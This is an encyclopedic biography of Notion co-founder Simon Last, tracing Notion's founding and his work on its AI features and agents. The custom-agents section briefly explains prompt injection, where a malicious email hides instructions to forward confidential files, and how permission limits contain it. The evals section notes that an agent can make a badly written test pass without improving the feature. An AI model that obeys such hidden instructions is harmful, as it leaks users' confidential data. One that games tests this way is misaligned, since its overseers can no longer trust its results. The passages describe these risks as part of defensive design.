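# Simon Last: co-founding Notion and leading its AI work

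## Education, first jobs and the founding of Notion

Simon Last is an American software engineer and a co-founder of Notion, a San Francisco company whose workspace application of the same name lets people write documents, keep databases and track tasks, alone or with colleagues. Last joined while he was in college, rebuilt the product from scratch with Ivan Zhao, the chief executive, and has led Notion's work on artificial intelligence since late 2022.

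Every Notion page consists of blocks, which are units of content such as a paragraph, a to-do item or an image. A Notion database is a table whose rows are themselves pages and whose columns hold structured information, such as a date or a price. Last's later career centers on language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text, code or commands in response to requests. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and reading the results until it has finished a task.

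### Maryland and two early jobs

Last studied at the University of Maryland, College Park. Neilda Gagne, in *Notion*, a company profile from the research arm of the investment firm Contrary, writes that he graduated in computer science. But in Megan Finnerty's *Augmenting Human Intellect, No Code Required*, an article published by Notion's investor Sequoia Capital, Zhao recalls that Last came for an internship and then dropped out to work on Notion full time. In a post on X, Notion (2026) quoted a speaker, evidently the third co-founder Akshay Kothari, who said that Last left college to become an intern and "never went back." Zhao hired Last and ought to know, so Gagne is probably mistaken about the degree, though Last may well have studied computer science.

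He had two jobs before Notion, one at the Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs science operations for the Hubble telescope, and one at Nebula, a cloud-computing start-up. Gagne describes him as a software engineer at both. Pipeseed's *Simon Last*, an entry in a database of investors, lists both as software engineering internships, which fits better with someone who was still a student when Zhao recruited him. Neither profile gives dates.

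### Meeting Zhao

Zhao had started working on Notion before he knew Last. He grew up in China and Canada, learned to program as a child, and studied cognitive science and art at the University of British Columbia. In his final year he built websites for artist friends and decided that they had taste but no good tools. He also read a 1962 paper by the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who wanted computers to raise people's capacity to solve complex problems. Zhao moved to San Francisco, took a job at the e-book company Inkling, and worked on a first version of Notion on the side.

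According to Finnerty, Zhao and an early Notion colleague were part of a small Twitter circle that shared experiments in visual programming, which means building programs by arranging things on a screen. The colleague pointed Zhao to Last's work. Last's portfolio included a program, apparently for children, that added body parts to a creature based on the user's answers to either/or questions. Zhao asked for a meeting, showed Last the Notion prototype and offered him the internship.

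In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Notion's Ivan Zhao*, Zhao places himself and Last in the "tools for thought" community, whose members trace their ideas back to Engelbart's generation. He says that if the two had not worked on Notion, they would have worked on another company doing the same thing.

### Who founded Notion

Fortune's *It isn't our goal for design to be distinctive* (2026) says Zhao and Last founded Notion in San Francisco in 2013. Gagne names the same two founders and counts Kothari, who joined as chief operating officer in August 2018, as the third co-founder. Notion calls all three co-founders in Anastasia Crew's *First Block with Notion Co-Founders Ivan Zhao and Simon Last*, its introduction to a podcast episode that Kothari hosted with Zhao and Last as guests. A list of six co-founders also circulates: Zhao, Last, Kothari, Chris Prucha, Jessica Lam and Toby Schachman.

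Kothari invested in Notion at the start but spent the next five years at LinkedIn, so his title reflects what he did from 2018 on. The three extra names, Prucha, Lam and Schachman, are harder to explain. Other people worked at Notion in its first years, at least one of whom joined before Last, and some left before the crisis of 2015. These three may have been among them. Last appears on every version of the list, even though the idea and the first prototype were Zhao's.

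### The first product

In 2013 Zhao and Last raised about $2 million from friends, relatives and other individual investors. They wanted people who cannot program to be able to make their own software. Zhao compared this to Lego, whose standard pieces anyone can fit together into whatever they need. So the first version was a programming tool that they hoped was simple enough for anybody to use.

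Hardly anybody wanted to make their own software. In Metacast's *Notion's lost years, its near collapse during Covid* (2025), the transcript of another podcast interview, Zhao recalls giving the tool to friends and investors and getting little response. He says most people wake up with a report to finish and do not care about creating software to help them finish it. He and Last took about two years to accept this. They then decided to hide the tool-making inside the kind of application people already used every day to write and organize work, an approach Zhao calls sugar-coating the broccoli.

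Zhao and Last had built the new application on Web Components, a Google-backed technology for assembling web pages from self-contained, reusable parts. This probably appealed to a company that wanted software to behave like Lego. But Web Components was new and unstable, and when something broke, they could not tell whether the fault was in their own code or the underlying libraries. Friends who tried the application lost what they had written. Gagne conflates the two failures, saying that the original programming tool crashed. According to Zhao, people ignored that tool, and the productivity application crashed.

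The solution was to switch to React, a library for building web interfaces that was then one of several contenders and has since become the standard choice. This meant rewriting the application when the company had almost run out of money.

### Kyoto

By 2015 some of the early team had left, and Zhao could see no way to keep the rest. He and Last let everyone else go. Finnerty writes that the decision fell to Zhao as the older founder, since Last had joined straight from college. In his account to Sequoia Capital, however, Zhao remembers becoming convinced on his own that layoffs were needed, but says he and Last decided on them together. Accounts of the number differ slightly. Gagne counts four employees. Zhao describes a company of five in one interview, which would mean three departures, and recalls saying goodbye to about five people in the other.

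They scrapped the code as well. Zhao's mother lent the company $150,000, in 2015 according to Fortune and after the relaunch according to Finnerty.

Morale was low and the two wanted a change of scene, preferably somewhere cheap. Neither had been to Japan. Zhao looked at Tokyo first, found the apartments too small to share, and settled on Kyoto, where living cost less than half as much as in San Francisco. They sublet their home and office in California and took in more than they spent.

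The sources give only an outline of Last's part in the rewrite. According to Gagne, Zhao designed for upwards of eighteen hours a day and Last wrote the code. Zhao's own account has more overlap between the roles. He told Finnerty that both of them sat at their laptops for eighteen hours a day and went out only to eat, and she describes them working on the same pages in the design program Figma, Zhao in one area and Last in another. In the Metacast transcript, Zhao says that each knew what the other was thinking, so they could move quickly through both technical and design questions. He calls himself a designer who can code. Most likely Last did more of the programming and Zhao more of the design, and each did some of both.

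This account comes almost entirely from Zhao, who has told it many times. When the Sequoia Capital interviewer pressed him on whether Kyoto itself had mattered, he said he thought he would have succeeded elsewhere, but that Kyoto made the better story. He says the rewrite took a year and a half, while Finnerty puts the time in Kyoto at a year.

### Blocks and databases

The rewritten version of Notion looks like a text editor, but each heading, paragraph and image is a separate block that the user can drag elsewhere on the page or turn into another kind of block. A line of text can become a to-do item, or a page of its own with more blocks inside. Gagne quotes Notion's phrase for this, "a bottomless bin of building blocks."

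Notion added a relational database to its editor in its second major release, in 2018. A relational database stores information in tables, and a row in one table can link to rows in another.

A Notion page for an office move might open with a heading, a paragraph giving the new address and three to-do items, each of them a block. Below these is a database of suppliers, with a row for each firm and columns for price, delivery date and status. The row for the moving company is also a page, which can hold notes from a phone call, a floor plan and another to-do list, all made of blocks. The user can view the same rows as a table, as a calendar arranged by delivery date, or as a board that groups the firms by status, and a date changed in one view changes in the others. Another column can link each firm to its invoices in a second database, which makes the databases relational.

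Someone who would never have set out to build an application for managing suppliers can more or less build one in Notion, inside what still looks like a document. The idea behind the failed product of 2013 thus survived in a more familiar form. Zhao told InVision that the modular design lets Notion do many different things while remaining one product. Finnerty singles out the views as the innovation, because they let each colleague arrange the same information to suit themselves.

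### Releases and growth to 2022

Finnerty dates Notion 1.0 to March 2016, and other accounts date it to August. Gagne gives March 2018, but that is almost certainly the date of Notion 2.0, because she also writes that Notion launched in 2016 on Product Hunt, a site where users vote for new technology products. Version 1.0 was free and offered word processing, drag-and-drop to-do lists, wikis and more than 30 templates. To win votes on Product Hunt, Zhao and Last asked Naval Ravikant, an early investor with a large Twitter following, to stay up until midnight and tell his followers about Notion. The plan worked, and people at other start-ups began using the product.

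Notion 2.0 followed in March 2018 with databases and project management. David Pierce praised it in *The Wall Street Journal*. The company started charging between $4 and $10 a month and turned a profit with a team of about eight.

Lenny's Newsletter attributes Notion's product-market fit, the point at which a product has clearly found people who want it, to the decision to start over. If so, the effect was slow, since Zhao dates product-market fit to 2019 or early 2020, about four years after the layoffs.

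Notion reached a million users in 2019, when it had around ten employees by Zhao's count. It had about 40 when the pandemic began, and remote work and students' TikTok videos then brought in users faster than the company could add capacity. On January 1, 2021, the service went down for four hours. Notion stored all its content in a single-server database that was running out of space, and it stopped building features for the next six months while it spread the content over several databases. By summer 2022 it had more than 20 million users and 300 employees, up from about 45 employees a year earlier.

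Gagne reports that investors valued Notion at $2 billion in April 2020 and at $10 billion in October 2021. She puts the 2021 investment at $275 million, while Finnerty puts it at $250 million.

Accounts of this growth hardly mention Last. Finnerty describes Zhao answering users on Twitter and Kothari spending his first six months on support tickets before hiring people to run new teams. Her main detail about Last is that Zhao thinks of him as his product co-founder and of Kothari as his business co-founder. Last's work is easier to follow from late 2022, when he and Zhao began building with language models.

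## The first AI features, 2022 to 2024

Last had followed language models for about three years before Notion built anything with them. In 2019 he and some colleagues visited the AI company OpenAI for a demonstration of GPT-3, a language model that it released the following year. They asked it why Colorado has so many chipmunks, and it made up an answer. Zhao tells this story in *The crucial moments and decisions leading up to the launch of Notion AI*, a company blog post from late 2023. He adds that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E was the first thing to really catch Last's attention, and that Last began posting its pictures to the company's Slack in early 2021.

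### The retreat and the model

In the fall of 2022 Notion got early access to GPT-4, which OpenAI released to the public in March 2023. "Playing with GPT-4 was the trigger for me," Last says in *Building Notion AI*, an AI Native Dev podcast interview. Zhao told Sequoia Capital that GPT-3 had seemed fine but GPT-4 was a religious experience. Some employees doubted him and asked whether this was another crypto craze.

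Around the same time, the whole company met for a retreat in Cancún. Zhao and Last spent much of that week in their hotel room with a few people from the product and engineering teams, building a prototype of a writing assistant. They stayed three days after everyone else left to finish it. Zhao says it felt exactly like Kyoto, though the two had worked alone there. He does not say who wrote which parts of the prototype.

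The retreat most likely took place in the second half of October 2022. Last dates the GPT-4 access to October 2022 in the AI Native Dev interview and to late 2022 in *Notion's Token Town*, an April 2026 Latent Space interview. Linus Lee, an engineer who joined the AI team in January 2023, said that year in Latent Space's *Building the AI × UX Scenius* that the retreat was around October and the prototype came in late October or early November. Zhao writes that Notion announced the product less than a month after the retreat, and he remembers the announcement coming two weeks before ChatGPT, which would be mid-November. Sequoia Capital's host puts the retreat in 2023, which must be a slip.

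It is harder to establish which model Last and Zhao saw. Both name GPT-4, and they ought to know what convinced them. Lee says it was GPT-3, though he acknowledges that he was not there. He also says the initial prototype ran on instruction-following models, an older type that takes a single request and responds to it. The one he names appears to be text-davinci-003, from the GPT-3 family. Lee worked on the product soon afterwards, so he ought to know what it ran on. Both accounts can be right. The founders probably decided to build the assistant because of GPT-4, but used a model of the GPT-3 generation to produce its text.

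### The writing assistant

GPT-4 also gave Last the idea of an assistant that would do work inside Notion on its own, but the assistant took years to get working. A writing tool suited the models of 2022 better. Most AI writing tools at the time looked like forms. The user filled in some fields, got a piece of text and pasted it elsewhere. Zhao and Last wanted the text to appear directly in the Notion page.

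Some of the team wanted to put the AI assistant in the menu that opened when a user typed a slash, which already listed nearly everything Notion could do. The founders chose to have the spacebar open the assistant instead because it was quicker, although early users told them it was not intuitive. They also turned the assistant on by default, since neither founder wanted to maintain one version of Notion with AI and another without. Customers on the Enterprise plan could switch it off.

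The user picks a ready-made action, such as summarizing the page or fixing the grammar, or types a request. Notion's software combines that choice or request with its own instructions and the relevant text, sends everything to the language model and puts the result in the page. Lee calls it a fairly straightforward use of language models with a thick layer of prompts, the written instructions given to the model.

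Those instructions were hard to write because the page to be summarized might be a news article, a bug report, meeting notes or a blank document, and no short description of a good summary covers them all. Lee's team came to rely on few-shot prompting, showing the model a handful of worked examples, including awkward ones, before giving it the real task. This became easier when Notion moved to models designed for chat, because the examples could be written as earlier exchanges in the same conversation.

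*Introducing Notion AI*, Zhao's announcement of November 2022, presents the assistant as a partner for drafting, brainstorming, editing and summarizing. It was a private alpha, an early version open only to people admitted from a waitlist. Zhao and Last were in Japan the week of the announcement, partly for an event with Notion users in Kyoto, and stayed up at night finishing the website and press demonstration. They hoped for a couple of hundred thousand sign-ups and got more than two million.

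Notion expected people to have the assistant write blog posts and emails from scratch. After ten weeks of testing, the company found that most testers wrote their own text and used AI to improve it, according to Engadget's *Notion's AI editor is now available to anyone who wants writing help*. Notion redesigned the assistant so that users could keep asking for changes until they liked the result. It released the new version to everyone on February 22, 2023, with 20 free responses and then a charge of $10 a month per person. Days later, it rewrote its website banner to present AI as a collaborator instead of a content generator, according to a Notion blog post.

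Some of Lee's friends tried the assistant and thought it was cool, but could not see where it fitted into their own work. Last similarly says in *How Notion Cofounder Simon Last Builds AI for Millions of Users*, a November 2024 interview with Every, that most people do not know what to type into an empty chat box. He says most people have no patience for exploring Notion's other features either, a lesson that goes back to the company's first product.

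### Autofill

In the spring of 2023, Notion released Autofill, which brought language models to its databases, along with a set of project-management features. The release was in May, according to TubeGraph's automated summary of Unsupervised Learning's *Ep 22* (2023), a podcast interview with Lee.

The user adds a column to a database and writes a prompt for it, much like a formula for a spreadsheet column. The model reads everything on each row's page and writes its answer in the cell. Lee gives the example of a database of customer interviews, with a page of notes for each one. One Autofill column could pull out the customer's main complaint, and another the competing products the customer uses.

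The writing assistant works only when the user asks, but an Autofill column can update itself whenever someone changes the page. This made Autofill the first of Notion's AI features to work in the background. Lee also liked that it keeps generated text in one place, so a reader can tell that the model wrote the text in that column and reasonably assume that a person wrote the rest.

Filling a column with Autofill takes far more computing than answering a single request, so Notion had to consider how much work a model could handle as well as how good its answers were. Users, especially those outside the United States, surprised the team by using Autofill for translation, and Notion added a ready-made prompt for it.

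### Q&A

Zhao and Last had discussed at the retreat how AI might help people find things in Notion. The result was Q&A, which answers questions using the contents of a user's workspace. Notion released it in beta on November 14, 2023, and sold it in the same paid add-on as the writing assistant and Autofill (Notion, 2023).

A workspace can hold thousands of pages, too many to give a model with every question, so the software first has to find the few relevant ones. Last says Notion "built an embedding index over all of Notion" to do this. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a question about days off can match a page about annual leave even if they share no words.

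Notion computes embeddings for its users' pages in advance and stores them in the index. When someone asks a question, the software computes an embedding for it and looks for the nearest stored ones. It then gives the matching text to a language model, which writes an answer and cites the pages it drew on so the user can check them. Notion's *Introducing Q&A* explains that Q&A draws only on pages the person asking has permission to view. Otherwise, anyone could learn the contents of a private page by asking about it.

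The team tested Q&A on themselves with a prototype that tried to answer every question asked inside the company. According to TubeGraph, the prototype was annoying, and complaints forced the team to improve it quickly. Questions about Notion itself, such as how to share a page, caused trouble because the answers were not in the user's workspace. Questions about what a team was doing "this week" were also a problem, because a page could match the subject perfectly but be a month out of date.

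### Exact queries and embeddings

Some questions need a different kind of search. In the Every interview, Last compares two questions about a customer database: how many sales the company made last quarter, and whether it has any customers in entertainment. He would answer the first with an exact database query and the second with embeddings. The invented rows below show why.

| Customer | Business | Sale closed | Amount |
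|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield Pictures | Film production | July 12, 2024 | $40,000 |
| Tarn & Sons | Roofing supplies | August 3, 2024 | $15,000 |
| Bluebottle | Video games | August 28, 2024 | $25,000 |
| Osprey | Dental clinics | September 19, 2024 | $10,000 |
| Moor Street Hall | Concert venue | October 4, 2024 | $30,000 |

If it is November 2024, last quarter ran from July through September. An exact query selects the rows with a closing date in those three months and adds up the amounts. It finds four sales totaling $90,000, and will return the same result every time until someone changes the data.

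An embedding search ranks rows by how close they are in meaning to the question, and all five rows are about sales. If the software passes the top three to the model, these might be Larkfield Pictures, Bluebottle and Moor Street Hall. The model's answer would then be three sales worth $95,000. That leaves out two sales and includes one from October, because dates just before and just after the end of the quarter are close in meaning. The error might go unnoticed, since $95,000 is close to the correct total. With five rows, the software could give the model the whole table, but a real company may have thousands of rows.

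For the entertainment question, an exact query for rows where the business is "entertainment" returns nothing, and the user wrongly concludes that the company has no such customers. Embeddings would place film production, video games and a concert venue near "entertainment" and roofing supplies much further away. But the ranking has no clear cutoff between entertainment and other businesses, so the language model still has to read the results and discard any that do not belong.

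Last wants the software to have both methods and sometimes combine them. To total last quarter's sales to entertainment companies, it would need to identify the three customers by meaning, then use an exact query to exclude the October sale and add up the other two, which gives $65,000. He says the hard part is the layer that decides which method suits a question. Notion was still working on this for databases in late 2024.

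He also considered having a model read every row for every question, which would make both embeddings and exact queries unnecessary. But this would be slow and expensive, and the totals might still be wrong. Another option would be to add an industry column and have Autofill fill it in, so that an exact query could find the entertainment companies. That works for questions people ask often. Last found that when AI designs a database, it readily proposes columns nobody needs, and he got better results by allowing only the columns the user's current tasks required.

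### Evals

Programmers normally test software by checking that the same input always produces the same output. A language model may word its answer differently each time, or get it right once and wrong the next time. A new instruction that corrects one answer can also spoil another that was fine before.

Last's solution is evals, repeatable tests of how well an AI feature does a given task. He told AI Native Dev that Notion logs failures, collects them into datasets and reruns the feature on them after each change. The aim is to make sure that those cases work and don't "regress," or break again later.

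Suppose someone asks Q&A what the marketing team is doing this week and gets last month's plan. An engineer saves the question, the date, the pages and the project that a correct answer has to mention. An answer passes if it mentions that project, however it is worded. If the search found the wrong pages, the engineer works on the search. If it found the right ones and the model misread the dates, the engineer changes the instructions to the model. The engineer then reruns this case with all the earlier ones, preferably several times, since a single correct answer could be luck.

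Notion asks users in a pop-up whether they will share their data, and the default answer is no. Because the team cannot simply collect the failures customers encounter, it tests on synthetic examples as well as real ones.

Sarah Sachs, who manages AI engineering at Notion, told Latent Space in 2026 that for the early evals, Last kept outputs in Google Sheets and needed someone to judge which looked good and which looked bad. Notion hired people with a background in language for this, including one who had dropped out of a linguistics PhD. Around late 2024, Last used a whiteboard to teach them GitHub, where programmers store and review code, so that they could make changes themselves.

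By 2026 Notion ran regression tests automatically on its code, with a required pass rate that allowed for some random failures. A new feature had to succeed on 80 or 90 percent of its test cases before launch. Sachs's team had also begun to assemble tests of which models passed only about 30 percent, because the older ones had become too easy. When Anthropic or OpenAI asked for Notion's opinion of an unreleased model, the older tests showed only that it was no worse than the last one.

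By then Last was interested in having coding agents, which write and run software, do the testing and repair. Notion rebuilt its eval system as a set of text commands that any coding agent can use. The agent downloads a dataset, runs the eval, picks a failure, looks for the cause and changes the code, while a person oversees the whole process. Last says this has worked extremely well, though he gives no figures. Sachs adds that it still takes a lot of supervision, much of it from people who are not software engineers. Somebody has to decide what a good answer looks like, and an agent can make a badly written test pass without improving the feature.

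## Building Notion's agents, 2022 to 2026

In late 2022, Last imagined an assistant with every tool that Notion gives its users. It would search, write pages and update databases in the background while its user did something else. Last told Latent Space that he and his colleagues called it an assistant because the word "agent" was not yet in common use, and that they tried to build it many times. In September 2025, Notion released a version that works on request, and in February 2026 it released one that works unattended.

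### Weak models and no standard for tools

An agent depends on tool calling, a model's ability to request a named operation in a form that software can carry out. Suppose someone asks an agent to postpone the moving company's delivery by a week. The model requests a search for the company. The harness, the software that surrounds the model and supplies its instructions, runs the search and returns the results. The model then requests the right row, reads the current delivery date and requests an edit.

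When Notion began building agents, there was no standard for tool calling, so Last's team designed its own, but the models could not use it reliably. Last says they were "too dumb" and that their context, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was far too short. An agent fills its context quickly because the instructions, the search results and every page it opens have to fit.

He remembers glimmers of success that never became robust enough for a product. That can happen when small error rates compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes a ten-step task without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time, which is enough for a good demonstration but not for work that nobody checks.

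### Fine-tuning

Notion tried to close the gap with fine-tuning, training an existing model further on examples of a task. The company worked with Anthropic and OpenAI at different times, and Sachs also mentions Fireworks, which hosts and customizes models. Notion wanted the models to use its tool-calling format over several turns, in which a model asks for an operation, reads the result and chooses the next step. Last did some of this training himself and says he burned a lot of time on it. The runs took so long that he checked every night before bed that all his experiments were running.

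He now considers it the wrong trade-off. Notion changes its tools every day, so a model fine-tuned on them would soon need retraining. Sachs sees each such project as a bet that no AI company will release a model with the same ability before Notion finishes, and so far that bet has not looked worthwhile.

When an agent goes wrong today, Last says, "99% of the time it's a bug in one of the tools." For example, an agent may keep putting deliveries on the wrong day because a tool returns dates without making clear whether the day or the month comes first. An engineer can fix that in an afternoon. The 99 percent is an offhand figure and applies to the models of 2026. Last says the models of 2022 were too weak, so better tools alone would probably not have made the first attempts work.

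Notion still trains models for a few purposes, chiefly ranking search results. On its AI-enabled business plans, most searches now come from agents. A person wants the best page at the top of the list, but an agent can read far more results, so including the right page matters more than placing it first.

### From JavaScript to Markdown

Last says Notion rebuilt its agent four or five times, while Sachs says it rebuilt the harness three or four times. Some changes replaced the whole design and others only one layer, which may be why the counts differ.

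In the first version, from late 2022, the model wrote JavaScript that called Notion's functions. Models at that time wrote code badly, so the team gave this up.

It turned next to XML, a notation that puts a label around every piece of content. The team designed an XML format that matched Notion's blocks exactly. Software could convert a page to XML and back without losing anything, and the model could issue commands to change the page. A to-do item might have looked something like this (an invented illustration, not Notion's actual format):

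```xml
<block id="7f3a" type="to_do">
  <property name="checked">false</property>
  <property name="title">
    <text>Call the moving company before </text>
    <text bold="true">Friday</text>
  </property>
</block>
```

This suited Notion's programmers, but the models had not learned the format in training. The instructions had to teach it to them each time, using up some of the short context, and the results were still poor. The team replaced it with a version of Markdown, a plain-text notation that is common on the web and that models already handle well. The same invented item in Markdown takes one line:

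```markdown
- [ ] Call the moving company before **Friday**
```

Notion kept ordinary Markdown as the base and added notation for its own features. It also stopped requiring every page to convert perfectly, so the model might not see every detail.

Databases had a similar problem. Notion's public interface for programmers expects queries in JSON, a format for structured data. Last calls Notion's version of it crazy and rather limiting, although it fits the way the company represents databases internally. Take the question of which pending suppliers cost more than $1,000, with the earliest delivery first. As an illustrative JSON filter, it looks like this:

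```json
{
  "filter": {
    "and": [
      { "property": "Status", "select": { "equals": "Pending" } },
      { "property": "Price", "number": { "greater_than": 1000 } }
    ]
  },
  "sorts": [
    { "property": "Delivery date", "direction": "ascending" }
  ]
}
```

In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, the same question could be:

```sql
SELECT name, price
FROM suppliers
WHERE status = 'Pending' AND price > 1000
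ORDER BY delivery_date;
```

The model has to get every bracket and property type right in the first version. The second is shorter and uses SQL, which models write well. SQL can also add up the prices, while the filter above only selects and sorts rows.

Last's team decided to present every Notion database to the model as if it were a database in SQLite, a small and widely used database program. By luck, Notion had already started a project to run its database queries on a cluster of SQLite databases before the agents came along. The lesson Last draws is to design for what the model can use and to hide any complexity in Notion's system that the model does not need.

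### From worked examples to a hundred tools

Sachs pointed out that this part of Last's story took place only about a year and a half before they spoke, which would be the fall of 2024. The harness still relied on few-shot prompting, as the writing assistant had. All the worked examples were in one long text, and the model gave some more weight than others depending on their order, so a new example for one feature could disrupt another. Only five or six people could approve changes.

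Notion replaced the examples with descriptions of what each tool is for and let the model work out when to use it, which newer models follow instructions well enough to do. Each product team could now write and test its own tools. The engineers who had worked out how to merge offline edits to a page, for example, handled cases where two agents change the same block. Sachs considers this the biggest reason the company could add to its agent faster, though the small group that had controlled the examples had to become a platform team very quickly. Two teams once accidentally gave their tools the same name, which crashed the agent when it ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet but not on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

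The model received descriptions of all its tools with every request, so requests grew longer as engineers added tools. Sachs says even "hello" came to use thousands of tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies use to measure and charge for a model's work. Quality also suffered, because an engineer could add a tool for a minor feature and the model would start calling it when it should not.

The solution was progressive disclosure, which means showing the model each tool only when the model needs it. An agent asked to move a meeting can look up the calendar tools and ignore those for formatting a table. By April 2026 Notion's latest agent had more than 100 tools, and Last expected custom agents to get the same system within a couple of weeks. Last wants users to ask the agent to list its tools, because people who know what the tools do can write better instructions.

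daily.dev's *From Coder to Manager*, a summary of a March 2026 interview with Last, says Notion now rewrites its harness every six months to keep up with the models.

### The agent of 2025

Last says the turning point was a Claude Sonnet model. He is unsure whether it was 3.6 or 3.7 but places it in early 2025, which fits 3.7, released that February. Notion then started building the agent it shipped later that year. His team had already moved to Markdown and SQLite by then, so better models were probably not the only reason this attempt succeeded.

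The agent came out on September 18, 2025, as the main feature of Notion 3.0. A user could ask it to gather customer feedback from Slack, Notion and email, sort it into a database and report back when finished. Notion said the agent could work for 20 minutes at a time across hundreds of pages, according to Windows Report's *Notion 3.0 Launches With AI Agents at the Core*. Notion's *Releases / 3.0* (2025) adds that users could choose among models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and that the agent followed existing permissions.

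### Custom agents and their permissions

A custom agent runs in the background with permissions its user grants in advance when setting it up. It starts at a scheduled time or in response to an event, such as a new email. One of the Latent Space hosts built one in about 15 minutes to handle applications for a co-working space. When an application reaches his inbox, the agent adds a row to a database, searches the web for the applicant and fills in what it finds.

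Last says custom agents have much the same abilities as the 2025 agent but took longer to build because they had to be more reliable. When nobody is watching to stop an agent that misreads a request, the mistake may go unnoticed for days.

Permissions also took several attempts. Q&A could check which pages the person asking was allowed to see, but a custom agent may answer a whole Slack channel. If the agent can read salary records that some people in the channel cannot, its answers could reveal the salaries to them. Sachs says the hard part was designing the product so that administrators would understand this risk.

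A custom agent starts with no permissions, and its owner has to grant each one. In Last's example, an owner can trust an agent that may read email but not send it. The agent cannot change its own permissions. If it fails, the owner can press a button to have it fix itself. This opens a chat where the agent shows the owner its proposed changes and asks for confirmation before making them.

These limits also help against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent will read. A malicious email might contain instructions to forward confidential files, but an agent without permission to send anything could not carry them out. Notion's *Introducing Custom Agents* warns that the risk extends to uploaded documents and internal messages, and advises users to review unfamiliar content before giving an agent access to it. Notion logs every run, and users can undo an agent's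 changes.

Last would like agents to have more freedom than this. He now thinks "everything is a coding agent," a return to the idea behind the failed JavaScript version. An agent that can write and run code can build a tool it lacks and repair one that breaks. No Priors' *From Coder to Manager* (2026), the interview that daily.dev summarizes, describes Notion's agents as already able to build their own connections to other software. But code run from a command line may expose the credentials for a user's other accounts. For narrow jobs, Last still favors the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, because an agent using it can only call the tools it has.

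### The set-up chat and the launch

The main screen for custom agents was originally a page of settings, and the user tested the agent separately. Shortly before the launch, the team made the chat the main screen and moved the settings to a side panel that shows changes as the agent makes them. The user describes a job, and the agent writes its own instructions, helps test them and later does the work in the same chat. Notion nicknamed the new design "flippy."

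The change delayed the launch by about a month. Three engineers from three different teams built it, and early testers had to relearn the process. Last calls the delay painful but says the team was enthusiastic because the chat was so much better. Fortune reports that the AI chat is the only part of Notion where the technology forced an interface change.

Last and Sachs both have experienced users in mind, but they describe the aim slightly differently. Last says they try to make set-up as easy as possible while keeping the product sophisticated. Sachs says they deliberately do not make it as easy as possible, because hiding too much from users would make the agents less capable.

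Custom agents went into public beta on February 24, 2026. Testers had already built more than 21,000, and Notion was running another 2,800 internally, more than it had employees. According to Notion's launch post, the company's most-used agent is one that "our co-founder" built to route product feedback. The co-founder must be Last, since Notion's (2026) release notes link to "Simon's demo" of the product-feedback agent. Sachs describes a similar agent that reads bug reports in Slack, decides which team should deal with each one, files a task and replies in the channel.

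The number of agents people create is a poor measure of how useful they are, especially when creating them is free. The employment company Remote, a customer, gave Notion more informative figures. Its IT agents routed more than 95 percent of requests correctly but resolved only a little over a quarter without human help.

Custom agents were free until May 3, 2026, when Notion began charging credits for them based on the work they did. Sachs says the company could not have afforded to include them in the normal subscription. If every Autofill cell ran an agent on Anthropic's Opus model, she says, the bill would be billions of dollars.

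### Thirty agents and a manager

One of Last's colleagues had built more than 30 custom agents for Notion's sales and marketing staff. Some researched customers and others sorted feedback, and he had made a database to keep track of them. The colleague was getting over 70 notifications a day, mostly because agents were stuck and needed something from him.

Last helped the colleague add one more agent to manage the rest. They created a database of issues where any agent could file a report when it got stuck. The manager agent read the reports, helped find and fix the faults, and could call on the other agents directly. The colleague's notifications fell to about five a day.

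Last told this story shortly after it happened. He says the arrangement works pretty well but does not say how often the manager agent solved problems correctly, so the drop mainly shows that his colleague had fewer interruptions.

The issue database needed no new feature, since people can already report problems to one another in a Notion database. Agents' memory also uses existing features. The owner gives an agent a page it can edit, and the agent keeps notes there that the owner can read and correct. Last prefers to try an idea with existing features first and build a dedicated one only if many people find the idea useful. The ability for one agent to call another directly was new, and he expected Notion to release it the following week.

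### Notion's agent products since the launch

Notion has released agent features steadily since then, and its announcements rarely say who built them. In April 2026, it brought custom agents to Autofill (Notion, 2026). In June, it announced that it would close its email application, Notion Mail, on September 22 because agents now did most of what an inbox used to do, Stan (2026) reported in *Notion Mail shuts down as AI agents make the traditional inbox obsolete*. Last had suggested in April that the application might become little more than a ready-made agent for managing email. Notion released an iPhone application for agents on July 7, Hall (2026) reported in *Notion just launched a brand-new iPhone app called Agents*.

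By September, developers could run their own code on Notion's servers as tools for custom agents, and a limited test let outside agents such as Claude and Codex work inside Notion, according to Foroudian's *Notion Developer Platform for Custom Workflows* (2026). Version 3.7, released between mid-August and mid-October, added a shared library of skills, which are reusable instructions for agents. In the release notes, Notion also presents agents that call other agents as a general feature, and says Remote saves $500,000 a year by running its IT help desk on five agents. On October 19, Notion announced that it had rebuilt its agents again, "to do more for less." In December it joined OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia in an open letter arguing that people should be able to take their documents, instructions and skills from one company's agent to another's (Interoperable Context, 2026).

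## What Last's own job at Notion has been

### Co-founder or chief technology officer

Last calls himself a co-founder of Notion, but others often call him its chief technology officer. Gagne's profile for Contrary Research gives him that title, and AI Native Dev introduced him as "Co-founder, CTO." But other people have held the post since at least 2023.

Michael Manapat was Notion's chief product and technology officer in May 2023, when Rachitsky asked him about the company's planning in *How Notion builds product* (2023). Fuzzy Khosrowshahi became chief technology officer that December, according to The Org's *Fuzzy K*. In *Welcome, Fuzzy Khosrowshahi*, Zhao introduces him as the creator of Google Sheets, who spent 15 years at Google and then ran product engineering at Slack.

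Zhao told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that his chief technology officer had been there for the last three years and that there had been another one before. He named neither, but he must have meant Khosrowshahi, who had been in the post for about two and a half years, and Manapat before him.

Last may well have been chief technology officer in the early years, when Notion had hardly anyone else to do the job, and some writers may have kept the old title. By August 2024 he was signing letters as "Cofounder." He is not formally head of AI either. When he and Sarah Sachs appeared together on Latent Space, the hosts described him as Notion's co-founder and Sachs as its head of AI.

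Last does not sit on Notion's board. When the company first named its directors publicly, Upstarts Media listed Zhao and five people from outside the company. Kothari is not on the list either.

### Looking ahead and starting again

"I'm not a manager," Last told Latent Space, comparing himself with Sachs. He described his role as thinking a little ahead, making sure Notion builds on the right model capabilities, and writing prototypes. When a new model comes out, he asks what the team would do if it rethought or rewrote everything. He says he does this "in a loop every six months," about as often as Notion rebuilds its agent harness.

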